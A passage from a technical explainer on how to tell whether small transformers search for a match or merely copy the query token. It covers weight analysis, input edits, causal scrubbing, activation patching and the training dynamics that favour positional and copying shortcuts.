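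However, a failed extraction doesn't show that a model uses a shortcut. The method succeeded on only nine of the 14 formal languages on which models generalised. It also failed on an earlier version of the two-layer copying model that already scored 81 per cent on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. In such cases, layer normalization seems to matter too much for a fixed linear map to replace it. A successful extraction doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because query copying is a very short program and a model that relied on it should be easy to decompile.

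### What weights can and cannot settle

For a small vocabulary, a researcher can inspect the tables for each route directly. With a language model's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarise it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue means that the combination raises its own tokens' scores, which suggests copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model they studied were copying heads.

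The test works on average but can be wrong for individual tokens, as this table for a vocabulary of two tokens illustrates:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are both positive. But the first column shows that reading the first token lowers that token's score by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so the head would copy only the second token. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not proof.

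Weights also show only which routes are available. A head's contribution depends on its attention, which varies with the input, and another component may cancel or duplicate that contribution. A model can contain both an induction circuit and a strong direct path, and its answer then depends on which contributes more to the score. Attention maps don't resolve this either. As Elhage and colleagues note, heads often attend to a default token when nothing relevant is present, and that token's value vector is small, so a high attention weight may have little effect.

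Decompiling the model tests its routes by their effect on the output, but the result depends on the test inputs. On the location task with 64 values and one swap, the one-line copying program would give the same output as a perfect searching model on about 97 per cent of inputs, which is above the 90 per cent criterion. Since the method prefers the shortest program that passes, it could wrongly describe the searching model as copying. Measuring the match only on separating inputs would avoid this error, because the copying program would never agree with a model that searches correctly on those inputs.

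## How do input edits tell copying from searching?

Separating inputs make it possible to test for query copying without looking inside the model. A researcher edits an input, runs the model again and checks which rule predicts the new output. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down every rule that could explain the model's training score, precisely enough to compute its answer on any input.
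2. Find inputs on which these rules give different answers.
3. Change one thing in such an input and leave the rest alone.
4. Compare the model's output with the answer that each rule predicts.

The test can only decide between the rules on the list, so the list should include more than searching and query copying. For tasks where a model must find a match and copy what follows it, *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) mentions two other ways to succeed. The model can memorize, or it can use a simpler kind of retrieval that works when the match differs statistically from the other tokens, for instance in its average value.

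### Four edits on one sequence

Suppose the model is again given the sequence C A F B D with query token A, and that it follows one of three rules. It might search for the match and output the token after it, repeat the query token, or use a positional shortcut and output whatever token is at position 3. The table shows what each rule would output before and after four edits.

| Edit | Sequence and query token | Searching | Query copying | Positional shortcut |
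|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | C A F B D, A | F | A | F |
| replace the successor F with G | C A **G** B D, A | G | A | G |
| change the query to B | C A F B D, **B** | D | B | F |
| move the pair A F to the end | C B D **A F**, A | F | A | D |
| replace the match A with E | C **E** F B D, A | no match | A | F |

Replacing the successor F with G tests whether the answer depends on the token that the model is supposed to read. A model that searches changes its output from F to G, while one that copies still outputs A. This edit can't detect the positional shortcut, because a model that reads whatever is at position 3 would also output G. It does detect a model that has memorized F as the answer to A, since that model would still output F.

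Changing the query separates all three rules, but only if the researcher looks at what the output becomes. The output changes both under searching (from F to D) and under query copying (from A to B), so a researcher who recorded only whether it changed could easily mistake query copying for search.

Moving the pair doesn't change the right answer, F, but the positional shortcut now gives D. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) built a whole test set this way in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*. In their training data, the length of the sequence always determined the position of the match. They then moved the match and counted how often the model output the token that the positional shortcut would pick.

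A positional rule could also count backwards from the query. In the original input, F is both at position 3 and three places before the query, and moving the pair doesn't distinguish these two rules because the length stays the same. Adding two new tokens at the front distinguishes them. In E G C A F B D with query token A, position 3 holds C, while the token three places before the query is still F. Adding only one token would put A at position 3, so the positional shortcut would give the same answer as query copying.

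Removing the match is the weakest of the four edits, because the right answer then depends on the version of the task. If the right answer is the query token itself, a searching model and a copying model give the same output, so the edit can't tell them apart. If training never included a sequence without a match, it isn't clear what a searching model should do.

### Edits in the location task

In the location task of design C, positions count from 0, and each value equals its position except for two that have been swapped. For the list 0 1 5 3 4 2 6 7 and query token 5, searching gives 2 and copying gives 5. Only the two swapped values are useful as queries, because searching and copying give the same answer for all the others.

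Lists with a single swap can't distinguish searching from another rule. Given query token 5, a model could output the token at position 5, which is 2, without searching for the token 5. This rule gives the right answer for every query because the two swapped values trade places. Rotating three values distinguishes all three rules. In 0 1 5 3 2 4 6 7 with query token 5, searching still gives 2 and copying still gives 5, but reading the token at position 5 gives 4.

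### The copying score

The result of such a test is a share. If a model answers $k$ of $N$ separating inputs with the query token, its copying score and the approximate 95 per cent margin of error are:

$$c = \frac{k}{N}, \qquad \pm\, 1.96\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{N}}$$

For a score of 50 per cent on 200 inputs, the margin is about 7 percentage points either way. Halving it takes 800 inputs. The formula is unreliable for scores near 0 or 100 per cent. If the model never outputs the query token on 200 inputs, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent.

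The count must exclude inputs on which the two rules agree. In design B, the successor of the first match is the query token in 64 per cent of examples, so a model that searches perfectly would output the query token on 64 per cent of all inputs, but on none of the separating inputs, where the rules disagree.

A model can have a low copying score without searching. For example, a model that guesses at random among ten tokens gives the query token and the right answer each 10 per cent of the time. It helps to report the shares of answers that match searching, copying, and neither.

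The margin of error also assumes that the inputs are independent, which isn't true of four edits of the same sequence or of sentences built from the same template. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin keep related prompts together by resampling whole templates first, then the items within each template. But they had only three or four groups of templates, so their margins of error are uncertain.

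The inputs should also cover many tokens. In an experiment on a two-layer language model, a researcher compared random sequences containing A B and ending in A with the same tokens in shuffled order. The intact order raised the score of B for nearly all tokens, but by very different amounts. Relative to random tokens, tokens with embeddings similar to B's gained roughly half as much as B did. A wrong answer that resembles the right one may therefore come from an imprecise search.

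### A test on repeated blocks of letters

Input edits can also check a conclusion drawn from a model's weights. One researcher trained attention-only transformers with 5,000 to 10,000 parameters on 24-letter sequences, each made of a six-letter block written four times, such as ABCDEFABCDEFABCDEFABCDEF. One model had two layers, and another had a single layer with smeared keys, the change mentioned earlier that puts information about the previous token into each key.

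Both models had learned the opposite of query copying. The eigenvalues of the direct path were almost entirely negative, so each letter lowered its own score. This suits the training data, where a letter follows itself only about one time in 26.

It also suggests that the models should do badly on blocks such as AABBCC, which are possible but rare in the training data. The loss, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the correct letters, rose from 1.24 to 2.31 for the one-layer model and from 1.40 to 2.31 for the two-layer model. But the direct path may not be the only reason. The letter after A is A in one place and B in another, so a model that searches for a single matching letter would also struggle.

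The researcher then built a sequence on which the two models should disagree. Judging by its weights, the one-layer model mostly copied the letter five places back. With six-letter blocks, this is always the right next letter, so the model had learned a positional shortcut. The researcher was less sure about the two-layer model, which seemed to avoid the most recent letters and copy from the first occurrence.

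The test sequence began with two different blocks, XYZRSTABCDEF. The one-layer model should continue it with the recent block and the two-layer model with the first one. The table gives the loss on each possible continuation.

| Continuation | One-layer model | Two-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| XYZRSTXYZRST | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| ABCDEFABCDEF | 0.73 | 6.42 |

Both predictions were right, though the margin was small for the one-layer model. The two models had similar losses on ordinary sequences, so this difference did not show up in their usual test score.

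The result also raises doubts about whether the two-layer model searches for matches. In both continuations, almost every letter is one that followed an earlier match, since B came after A just as Y came after X. A model that finds the match and predicts the letter after it should therefore do well on both. But the two-layer model's loss is 6.42, about twice the 3.26 it would get by giving all 26 letters equal probability. It may be reading from fixed positions in the first block, which is possible because the block length is constant.

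### Causal scrubbing

A few well-chosen sequences can refute a hypothesis about the mechanism, but a vague hypothesis may pass too easily. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test. The researcher first states which internal signals matter and what each one depends on, then replaces every signal that supposedly doesn't matter with its value on another, randomly chosen input. If the hypothesis is correct, these replacements shouldn't hurt the model's predictions.

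The method's developers used it to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer attention-only language model with eight heads per layer. They used ordinary web text and looked only at predictions after tokens for which repeated patterns are especially informative. The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received an unrelated text. They then measured how much of this 0.053 increase the model recovered when the induction heads received only the signals named in each hypothesis.

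| What the induction heads use, according to the hypothesis | Difference recovered |
|---|---|
| value vectors depend only on the embedding of the token there | 90% |
| key vectors depend only on the previous-token head | 79% |
| query vectors depend only on the embedding of the current token | 51% |
| all three | 35% |

The standard account therefore describes these heads poorly, even though they look like textbook examples on an attention map. A broader hypothesis did better, bringing the figure to 76 per cent. It let the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens and accounted for how the first-layer heads attend on average.

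Much of the remaining gap came from three first-layer heads that often attend to earlier copies of the current token. The positions they attend to vary from text to text, but their output barely changes because every copy carries the same token. When the developers treated these heads as if they always attended to their own position, the recovered share rose to 86 per cent. Allowing for some irregular behaviour of the previous-token head raised it to 89 per cent.

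The same approach could test for query copying. To test the hypothesis that the answer depends only on the query token, the researcher would replace every other token with a random one. A pure copying model would give the same answers as before, while a searching model's answers would change. A high recovered share is informative only if the hypothesis is specific, because a hypothesis under which every signal is important requires no replacements and recovers 100 per cent by definition.

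### Inputs unlike the training data

Input edits can produce inputs unlike any in training, and a model that normally searches might then fail for reasons unrelated to copying.

The objection applies to some edits more than others. If the training sequences consist of random tokens, replacing F with G or changing the query to B gives another ordinary sequence. But removing the match gives a sequence unlike those in training if every training sequence contained a match, and so does rotating three values if the task only had swaps.

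When the agreement rate is below 100 per cent, the researcher can avoid the problem by taking separating inputs from the training distribution. In the location task with eight values, these inputs make up a quarter of all examples. If the agreement rate is 100 per cent, the training distribution contains no separating inputs. Searching then fits the training data no better than copying does, and an edited input shows only how the model extrapolates.

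The pattern of errors also helps distinguish copying from searching. A copying model outputs the query token every time, whereas a searching model disrupted by an unusual input should make errors spread across different tokens, since searching does not particularly favor the query token.

Control edits can show whether any change to the input would have had the same effect. In C A F B D, replacing C with E should leave the output of all three rules unchanged. Dahiya and Blondin used such a control in their work on repeated names, and changing a nearby filler word had a much smaller effect than changing the repeated name.

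They also point out that replacing the second mention of a name, their main edit, removes the repetition but also puts a different name in the sentence. Similarly, the query edit in the table changes the query token and also moves the match from position 2 to position 4. An edit can rarely change exactly one thing, so a conclusion is safer if it rests on several edits with different side effects. For experiments that compare pairs of prompts, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends small variations for exploring and a wide range of prompts for confirming a hypothesis.

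### Models that mix rules

A model may also combine several rules, so a test that assigns it to just one can be misleading. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), Park, Lubana and colleagues drew the training sequences from a fixed set of random processes in which the next token depends only on the current one. They considered four possible algorithms. Each uses the frequencies of either single tokens or pairs, and either recalls the processes from training or relies only on the current sequence.

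Shuffling the input separates the algorithms that use single tokens from those that use pairs, because it preserves how often each token occurs but not their order. No single algorithm described the trained transformers under all conditions, but a weighted average of the four reproduced their output probabilities almost exactly. The weights depended on the amount of training and the length of the input.

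In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) designed a test set to measure such a balance directly. Each input contained two labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by a third image that showed one of the two characters again, which the model had to label. Since every character kept the same label throughout training, the model could either read the label from the input or remember it.

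The test set swaps the two labels in the input. A model that reads the input gives the swapped label and scores 100 per cent, while a model that relies on memory scores 0. Early in training, the model mostly read the input. Later its score fell through 50 per cent and eventually reached 0. This test separates reading the input from relying on memory, but inputs that separate searching from query copying work in the same way.

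A score of 50 per cent could also come from guessing between the two labels. Singh and colleagues ruled this out with two more test sets. One used new labels, so the model could only answer by reading the input. The other left out the matching image but kept its label, so the model could only answer from memory. For a long stretch of training, the model did better than chance on both.

The copying score can also miss a mixture of copying and searching, because it counts only the model's top answer. If the right answer always scores 3.0 and the query token 2.9, the copying score is 0, even though a slight change in the input could make the query token the top answer. The gap between the two scores is therefore worth recording too, along with how much each edit changes it.

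### Finding where the computation happens

An input edit shows what the output depends on, but not which part of the model is responsible. For example, the three routes for query copying described earlier all give A, B, A and A for the four edits in the table. A head that attends to identical tokens can attend to the query token itself even when no other token matches it.

Finding an induction head also doesn't show which rule the model uses. In Singh and colleagues' model, the second-layer induction heads barely changed as the model went from using the input to relying on memory, but the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.

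Activation patching can help locate the computation. It replaces an internal vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another, then lets the rest of the model run as usual. If replacing the vector at one position and layer changes the answer, that vector carried something the answer depends on. Patching can also separate routes that input edits can't. For example, replacing only the value vector at the match affects a head that copies from there, without affecting the direct path.

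### The donor problem

Patching can copy the donor run's answer into the original run. Suppose the original input is C A F B D with query token A, and the donor input is the same sequence with query token B. A searching model answers F to the original and D to the donor. If replacing the original run's vector at the final position with the donor's changes the output from F to D, the donor's vector may carry the query token B, which the model then looks up in the original sequence, or it may already contain the answer D.

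A better donor has an answer that appears nowhere in the original input. In C A F B G with query token B, the right answer is G. Each explanation now predicts a different output:

| What the patched vector does | Output |
|---|---|
| it has no effect on the search | F |
| it supplies the query token B, and the model searches for it | D |
| it supplies the query token B, and the model copies it | B |
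| it supplies the donor's finished answer | G |

In the standard induction circuit, patching the final position before the second layer should give D, and patching it after that layer should give G. The point where the output switches shows where the search takes place. A copying model should give B throughout.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) applied this idea to language models in *Mixing Mechanisms*. In one example, the original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The donor prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. They replaced the vector at the end of the original prompt with the corresponding vector from the donor.

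If the vector carries the pair's place in the list, the model should answer jam, because Ann's pair comes second in the donor and jam is in the second pair of the original. If it carries the name Ann, the model should answer ale. If it carries a pointer to the word pie, the model should answer pie. With lists of 20 groups, the small language model Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on place for groups at the start and end of the list. In the middle, place alone accounted for only about 20 per cent of its answers, and the name and the pointer contributed more.

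But pie is also the donor's answer, so this outcome doesn't show whether the vector held a pointer or the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the donor's answer to cod, a word missing from the original text. When they patched the last layer before retrieval, the model did not answer cod, which is consistent with a pointer because the text had no cod to retrieve. When they patched one layer later, the model did answer cod, so the first result can't be explained by a general inability to answer with words missing from the text.

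A patched answer can also pass through an induction circuit that is working normally. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes a test on strings of 25 random tokens, each repeated once. After a patch from a different random string, the model gave the donor's token a probability of 0.44 to 0.57 and the original string's token a probability near zero. The induction heads still attended to the token after the match, at 110 to 112 per cent of the normal level. From the output alone, someone might conclude that the patch had switched off the search. A random vector of the same size reduced this attention to 30 per cent of normal.

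To test whether certain heads were pushing the model towards a repeated name, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output with its average over many separate prompts in which no name repeats, rather than with its output on a single donor prompt. A donor prompt would have introduced a competing name, which could improve the result even if the heads had no such role. They also compared the correct name's score with that of an unrelated third name, because a fall in the repeated name's score alone could make the result look better than it was.

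Random noise also avoids introducing a donor's answer, but it can disrupt the model in other ways. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that adding noise to token embeddings produced internal activity unlike that on normal inputs. Swapping in another token, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower", avoids this, but the donor then has its own answer. An average carries no single answer, but it may not resemble the vector from any real input. If a real donor, an average and noise all lead to the same conclusion, that conclusion is unlikely to be a side effect of the replacement.

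## Why does training settle on a shortcut?

Training changes a model's weights in small steps that follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss falls fastest. If the agreement rate is high, query copying lowers the loss from the first step. Search usually takes longer to learn because it needs several parts that are of little use separately. Whether the model later learns to search depends on how much loss copying leaves and how strong the gradient towards search still is.

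### The first gradient step

The location task with eight values and one swap, which has an agreement rate of 75 per cent, is small enough to work out by hand. The calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose the model has only the direct path, a table $W$ with a row for each answer and a column for each query token. All entries start at zero, so each of the eight answers has probability 1/8. The loss on an example is $-\ln p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability of the right answer. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the table by

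$$\Delta W_{r,c} = \eta \,\Pr(q=c)\,\Big[\Pr(y=r \mid q=c) - \tfrac{1}{8}\Big]$$

The entries for repeating the query, where $r=c$, rise by $\eta \cdot \tfrac{1}{8}(0.75-0.125) = 0.078\,\eta$. All the others fall by $0.011\,\eta$. After a single step of any size, the query token has the highest score in every column, so the model reaches 75 per cent accuracy.

To search, the model needs an attention head that finds the query token in the list and reads its position. At the start all attention weights are equal, so the head returns an average over the list. Every list contains the same eight values and eight positions, so this average is always the same. It carries no information about location, so the table that reads positions from the head gets a gradient of exactly zero. The attention weights get no gradient either, because nothing yet uses the head's output. If the head also attends to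 the query token at the end of the input, its average varies with the query, but this only trains the head's own table to copy the query, at one ninth of the strength. Real models start from small random weights, so the training signal for search is weak rather than zero.

Search is easier to start learning in the item-label task of Muşat and colleagues, because the average over the context contains the right label. They proved that only 19 quantities can change when training starts from zero weights. The three that form the induction circuit grew, and the other 16 stayed small. One of those 16 copies the query item straight to the output, which doesn't help predict the label in this task because query items and labels were unrelated vectors.

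Their equations also suggest what would happen if the label equalled the query item in a share $a$ of the examples, though this is an extrapolation and not one of their results. With $N$ pairs in the context, the first gradient for copying would be proportional to $a$, and the one for reading out the retrieved average would be proportional to $(1+2a)/(2N+1)$. With ten pairs, copying would get the larger first gradient once $a$ passed about 5 per cent.

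### How much loss copying leaves

The table compares the average loss in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, for two tasks with eight values.

| Task | Before training | Best predictor from the query token alone | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| location, one swap | 2.08 | 1.05 | 0 |
| matched token | 2.08 | 0 | 0 |

The best query-only predictor for the location task gives the query token a probability of 0.75 and divides the rest among the other seven answers. Its loss is

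$$-0.75 \ln 0.75 \;-\; 0.25 \ln \frac{0.25}{7} \;=\; 0.22 + 0.83 \;=\; 1.05$$

The direct path stops growing when the query token's score is about 3.0 higher than each of the others. Giving the query token more probability would then raise the loss on the separating inputs by more than it lowers the loss elsewhere. About four fifths of the remaining loss comes from the separating inputs, and only a model that uses the list can remove that part, so training still favours search.

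When the label is the matched token, copying the query token already brings the loss to zero. Search can't lower the loss further, so neither longer training nor more data of the same kind favors learning it.

### Why search takes longer to form

Training can be slow to remove the loss that remains. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied this delay in two-layer, attention-only transformers. Each input contained two labelled images and a third to label, as in the group's later work on memory and context, but the labels were random in every sequence, so memorizing them did not help.

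With five possible labels, random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The models soon reached 50 per cent accuracy by giving equal probability to the two labels in the input. They stayed at this level for a long time, then rose abruptly to almost 100 per cent as induction heads formed. Guessing between the two labels is a partial solution, since a model can exclude the three absent labels without finding the match.

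To find the cause of the abrupt rise, Singh and colleagues fixed some of the model's computations at their correct values throughout training and let it learn the rest. They concluded that three parts of the induction circuit interact: the previous-token head, the second head's matching, and its copying of the label to the output. When they fixed two of the parts, the loss fell fairly smoothly while the model learned the third. When they fixed only the previous-token head, in the first layer, the loss still dropped abruptly, but this took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000.

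A simplified version of their toy model shows why the parts slow each other's learning. Suppose the output is the product $abc$ of three strengths, the target is 1 and the loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. The gradient for $a$ is then proportional to $bc$, and if all three strengths are 0.1, its size is about 0.01. Query copying through the direct path has only one such part, so the corresponding loss is $\tfrac12(1-a)^2$. At the same strength of 0.1, the size of its gradient is 0.9, about 90 times as large.

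More image classes slowed the matching, and more labels slowed the copying of the label to the output. Earlier work had often treated this copying step as easy. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* later found evidence that copying to the output also matters in language models. A measure that also included what a head writes was better at identifying the training examples that promote induction heads than one that only tracked whether the head attends to the right place.

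Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, examined what small transformers output while their attention is still forming. In their main task, the model reads 16 random numbers and writes the first one, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. It quickly learned to copy the first number. After that it mostly repeated itself. Within about 50 training steps, about 80 per cent of neighbouring outputs were equal, compared with about 6 per cent in correct sequences.

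This resembles query copying because each output repeats the token just before it, but the internal vectors suggest a different cause. Vectors at different output positions were distinct before the attention layer but almost parallel after it. The head's output probably outweighed the information about the current token, so the model gave nearly the same answer at every position.

Gopalani and Hu also found that multiplying the attention to the right positions by 10 from the start of training shortened the plateau and reduced repetition, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau and increased repetition. Starting with the attention weights and embeddings from the end of training removed the plateau, but starting with the MLP or embeddings from the end of training did not, so learning where to attend was the slow part of this task.

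### Two minima in a solvable model

A model can also settle on a shortcut because it has seen too few examples. Cui, Behrens and colleagues analysed this case for a single attention layer in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (2024). Their inputs were pairs of random vectors, and the target output mixed each pair with weights that depended partly on the vectors' content and partly on their positions.

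They found two minima of the training loss, meaning settings of the weights that no small change improves. At the positional minimum, the layer's attention depends on the tokens' positions, with some influence from their content. At the semantic minimum, it depends only on content. The positional minimum has the lower loss until the number of training examples per embedding dimension exceeds a critical value, and then the semantic minimum does. This value is generally higher when more of the target depends on position.

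The analysis compares the minima but doesn't show which one training reaches. To test their predictions, Cui and colleagues had to start gradient descent near each minimum, which for the semantic one required knowing the target's weights. From random starting points, training could reach either minimum or get stuck in a different one.

### Equal gaps in training, unequal gaps in the test

Kawata and colleagues followed the first steps of training in a task with a positional shortcut. Each sequence contains some irrelevant tokens, a trigger token, an output token, more irrelevant tokens and the trigger again. The model must then give the output token. During training, the two runs of irrelevant tokens, or gaps, have the same length $\ell$. The second trigger is therefore at position $2\ell+3$ and the output token is in the middle, at position $\ell+2$. A model can score 100 per cent in training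 either by searching for the first trigger or by reading the middle position. In the test, the gaps differ in length, so only searching works.

The model has one layer. The input vector at each position already includes the previous token, so the model doesn't need a previous-token head. All weights start at zero, and training consists of one large gradient step on the value matrix and one on the attention matrix, which combines queries and keys.

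In the first step, attention is uniform. The context contains the output token slightly more often than chance, so the value matrix learns to copy the tokens it reads. In the second step, the model learns to attend to the position where copying gives the right answer. This is both position $\ell+2$ and the position after the trigger, and the gradient strengthens both associations.

The learned attention matrix therefore has two terms. Leaving out some smaller effects, the score that a second trigger $w$ at position $T(\ell)=2\ell+3$ gives to position $j$ is

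$$s_j \;\propto\; \underbrace{\frac{q_\ell}{T(\ell)}\,[\,j=\ell+2\,]}_{\text{positional shortcut}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N_{\text{trg}}}\sum_{\ell'} \frac{q_{\ell'}}{T(\ell')}\,[\,z_{j-1}=w\,]}_{\text{induction head}}$$

Here $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with gap $\ell$, $N_{\text{trg}}$ is the number of different triggers, and $z_{j-1}$ is the token before position $j$. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The full positional term also favours position $\ell+3$, whose vector records the output token as its previous token.

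The positional association for a given length gets its signal only from sequences of that length, so mixing lengths weakens it. The induction term adds up the signal from all lengths, but it needs a separate association for each trigger, so having more triggers weakens it.

### The max-sum ratio

Kawata and colleagues measure this balance with the max-sum ratio, which divides the strongest positional signal by the sum over all gaps. They replace the sequence length with $\ell$, since the two grow together:

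$$R = \frac{\max_\ell \; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

If every training sequence has the same gap, the ratio is 1. If the gaps 3 to 8 are equally common, their shares cancel and the ratio is

$$R = \frac{1/3}{1/3+1/4+1/5+1/6+1/7+1/8} = \frac{0.333}{1.218} = 0.27$$

Longer gaps also lower the ratio, even if the range is no wider. For the six gaps from 13 to 18, it is 0.20.

The theorem gives two thresholds, both of order $1/N_{\text{trg}}$. If the ratio is below the lower threshold, the trained model answers correctly for every combination of gaps that fits within the maximum length, but if it is above the upper threshold, the model fails on some sequences. This holds with unlimited training data, and Kawata and colleagues prove a similar result for a large enough finite sample. The theorem fixes the thresholds only up to a constant factor, so we can't tell from it whether a ratio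 of 0.27 is low enough for two triggers.

In a model trained with two triggers and a vocabulary of 16 tokens, the attention matrix had a strong link from position 9 to position 5, the middle of the sequence, when every gap was 3. The induction term was also present but comparatively weak. When the gaps ranged from 3 to 8, the positional signal spread over several weaker links and the induction term dominated.

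If the gaps start at 1, widening their range is an inefficient way to lower the ratio, because the range must grow exponentially with the number of triggers. Starting with longer gaps requires a much narrower range, but the sequences are longer, and the compute needed for attention grows with the square of their length. Kawata and colleagues worked out which mixture of gaps needs the least compute if the threshold is exactly $1/N_{\text{trg}}$. The gaps run from 1 to $N_{\text{trg}}$, and the frequency of each is proportional to its length. For four triggers, the gaps 1, 2, 3 and 4 would make up 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the sequences. This mixture is only a rough guide, since the true threshold may differ by a constant factor and the proof assumes gaps of at least 4.

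### Errors on unequal gaps

The theory predicts two kinds of error when the gaps differ. Suppose a model trained on gaps 3 to 8 receives the sequence K M A F P R S U V W A, where A is the trigger. The gaps are 2 and 6, and the right answer is F.

| Rule | Position read | Output |
|---|---|---|
| search | 4 | F |
| assume equal gaps and read the middle | 6 | R |
| read the answer's place for the shortest training gap | 5 | P |
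| repeat the query token | 11 | A |

Kawata and colleagues call the error in the second row a pseudo-trigger error, because the model behaves as if the first trigger were just before the middle. The third row shows the leftmost error, which arises because the shortest gap usually leaves the strongest positional signal, and that signal can outweigh the others wherever the second trigger is.

They trained one-layer models on every range of gaps within 3 to 15 whose maximum exceeded its minimum, using 8,192 sequences for each model, and tested them on 1,024 sequences with unequal gaps. For a given minimum, accuracy tended to rise with the maximum. With more triggers, the models needed a wider range to succeed. Pseudo-trigger errors were most common when the range was narrow, and both kinds of error became rarer as the maximum increased. The error counts include cases where the shortcut gave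 the right answer, so they somewhat overstate the number of wrong answers.

Kawata and colleagues also tested more ordinary conditions. They trained a three-layer transformer with MLPs and separate query and key matrices, updating all weights together with AdamW, a standard training algorithm. The task used one trigger and gaps of up to 40. More varied gaps again improved accuracy and reduced both errors, though the transition was less sharp than in the one-layer model.

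These results also differ from those of Cui and colleagues on the value of more data. In their solvable model, the positional solution fits the target imperfectly, so the semantic solution does better with enough examples. With equal gaps, the positional shortcut fits every training sequence, so the model can learn it even from unlimited data and needs different data to avoid it.

### Does the result extend to query copying?

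The theorem of Kawata and colleagues concerns positional shortcuts, and extending it to query copying is an inference. In their setup, output tokens are never triggers, so the agreement rate is 0 and query copying is always wrong. The general principle plausibly carries over. Early training strengthens any association that predicts the answer, by an amount that depends on how the signal is spread in the data.

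The max-sum ratio doesn't apply to query copying. Varying the gaps weakens a positional shortcut but leaves the agreement rate unchanged, so it gives no direct reason to expect less query copying. The number of triggers also has a different effect, because all triggers share the same positional association, whereas the direct path has a separate entry for each query token. These separate entries produce the factor of 1/8 in the first calculation. More query tokens would therefore weaken copying as well as search.

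Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) prove a closer theorem in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, a sequel to the item-label study. They trained a two-layer transformer on pairs in which each common token has a usual partner. When the query is a common token, the model can search the context for its partner or use a memorized one. The data also contain rare tokens whose embeddings constantly change, so only search works for them. The model stores memorized partners in a direct table from the query token to the output. Query copying uses the same route, but the table's large entries are on the diagonal instead of off it.

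The model learned this table first, well before the induction circuit. When the researchers restricted training to the table and the three parts of the circuit, the order and timing were much the same. Their theorem states that once the table is strong, it multiplies the gradient for search by

$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v$$

where $f_r$ is the share of queries that are rare tokens and $f_v$ is the share of common queries whose partner in the context is not the usual one. The factor is the share of the data on which memory fails. If both shares are 10 per cent, search gets only 19 per cent of the gradient it would otherwise have. An easy edge lookup can take away supervision in a similar way in path-finding, the subject of the next section.

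The model of Musat and colleagues could also have learned to repeat the query token, but this would not have helped because no token in their data is its own partner. If the same reasoning applies to query copying, the factor is $1-a$, where $a$ is the agreement rate. This factor would be 25 per cent for the swapped list and zero for the matched-token task.

The figure of 25 per cent is probably too low, because the theorem's formula is exact only when the shortcut's score and the vocabulary are both very large. On the swapped list, the separating inputs keep the query token's lead at about 3.0. Suppose a head already retrieves the right location. The gradient for reading it out is then proportional to the average of $1-p(y)$, the probability that the model gives to wrong answers. This average is 0.875 before the model learns to copy. Afterwards it is

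$$0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.964 = 0.43$$

Copying therefore cuts this gradient by about half. The calculation leaves out the time the head needs to learn where to attend, which may well be the longer delay.

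## What happens when the answer is a path and the query names its end?

When the answer is a path through a graph, most of its nodes can be easy to predict even if finding the path requires a search. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed the path-star task so that only one node is hard to predict. In the graph, several arms of equal length lead away from a start node, and all nodes are different. The model receives the edges in random order, then the start node and a target node at the end of one arm. It has to write out the arm that leads to the target.

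Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with start 4, target 7 and these three arms:

- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The model's input contains only the nine edges in shuffled order, beginning with 9 1 and 10 6, followed by the query 4 7. The right answer is the path 4 8 2 7.

| Output | What is enough to predict it |
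|---|---|
| 4 | the query, which names the start |
| 8 | a search through the graph |
| 2 | the edge 8 2, once the model has 8 |
| 7 | the edge 2 7, once the model has 2, or the query, which names the target |

Node 8 is the hard one, because three edges leave the start and none of them shows which arm ends in 7. The model could follow every arm forwards and compare the ends with the target, but it is easier to trace the path back from 7 to 2 to 8, since only one edge leads into each node.

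### Teacher forcing and the Clever Hans cheat

Language models usually learn by teacher forcing, which means they predict each token of the answer from the true tokens before it, even if they would have written different ones. In the example, the model learns to predict 2 given 4 8, and 7 given 4 8 2. After training, it has to continue from its own output.

When the model is given 8, it can predict 2 by finding the edge that begins with 8 and reading its other node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this edge lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer.

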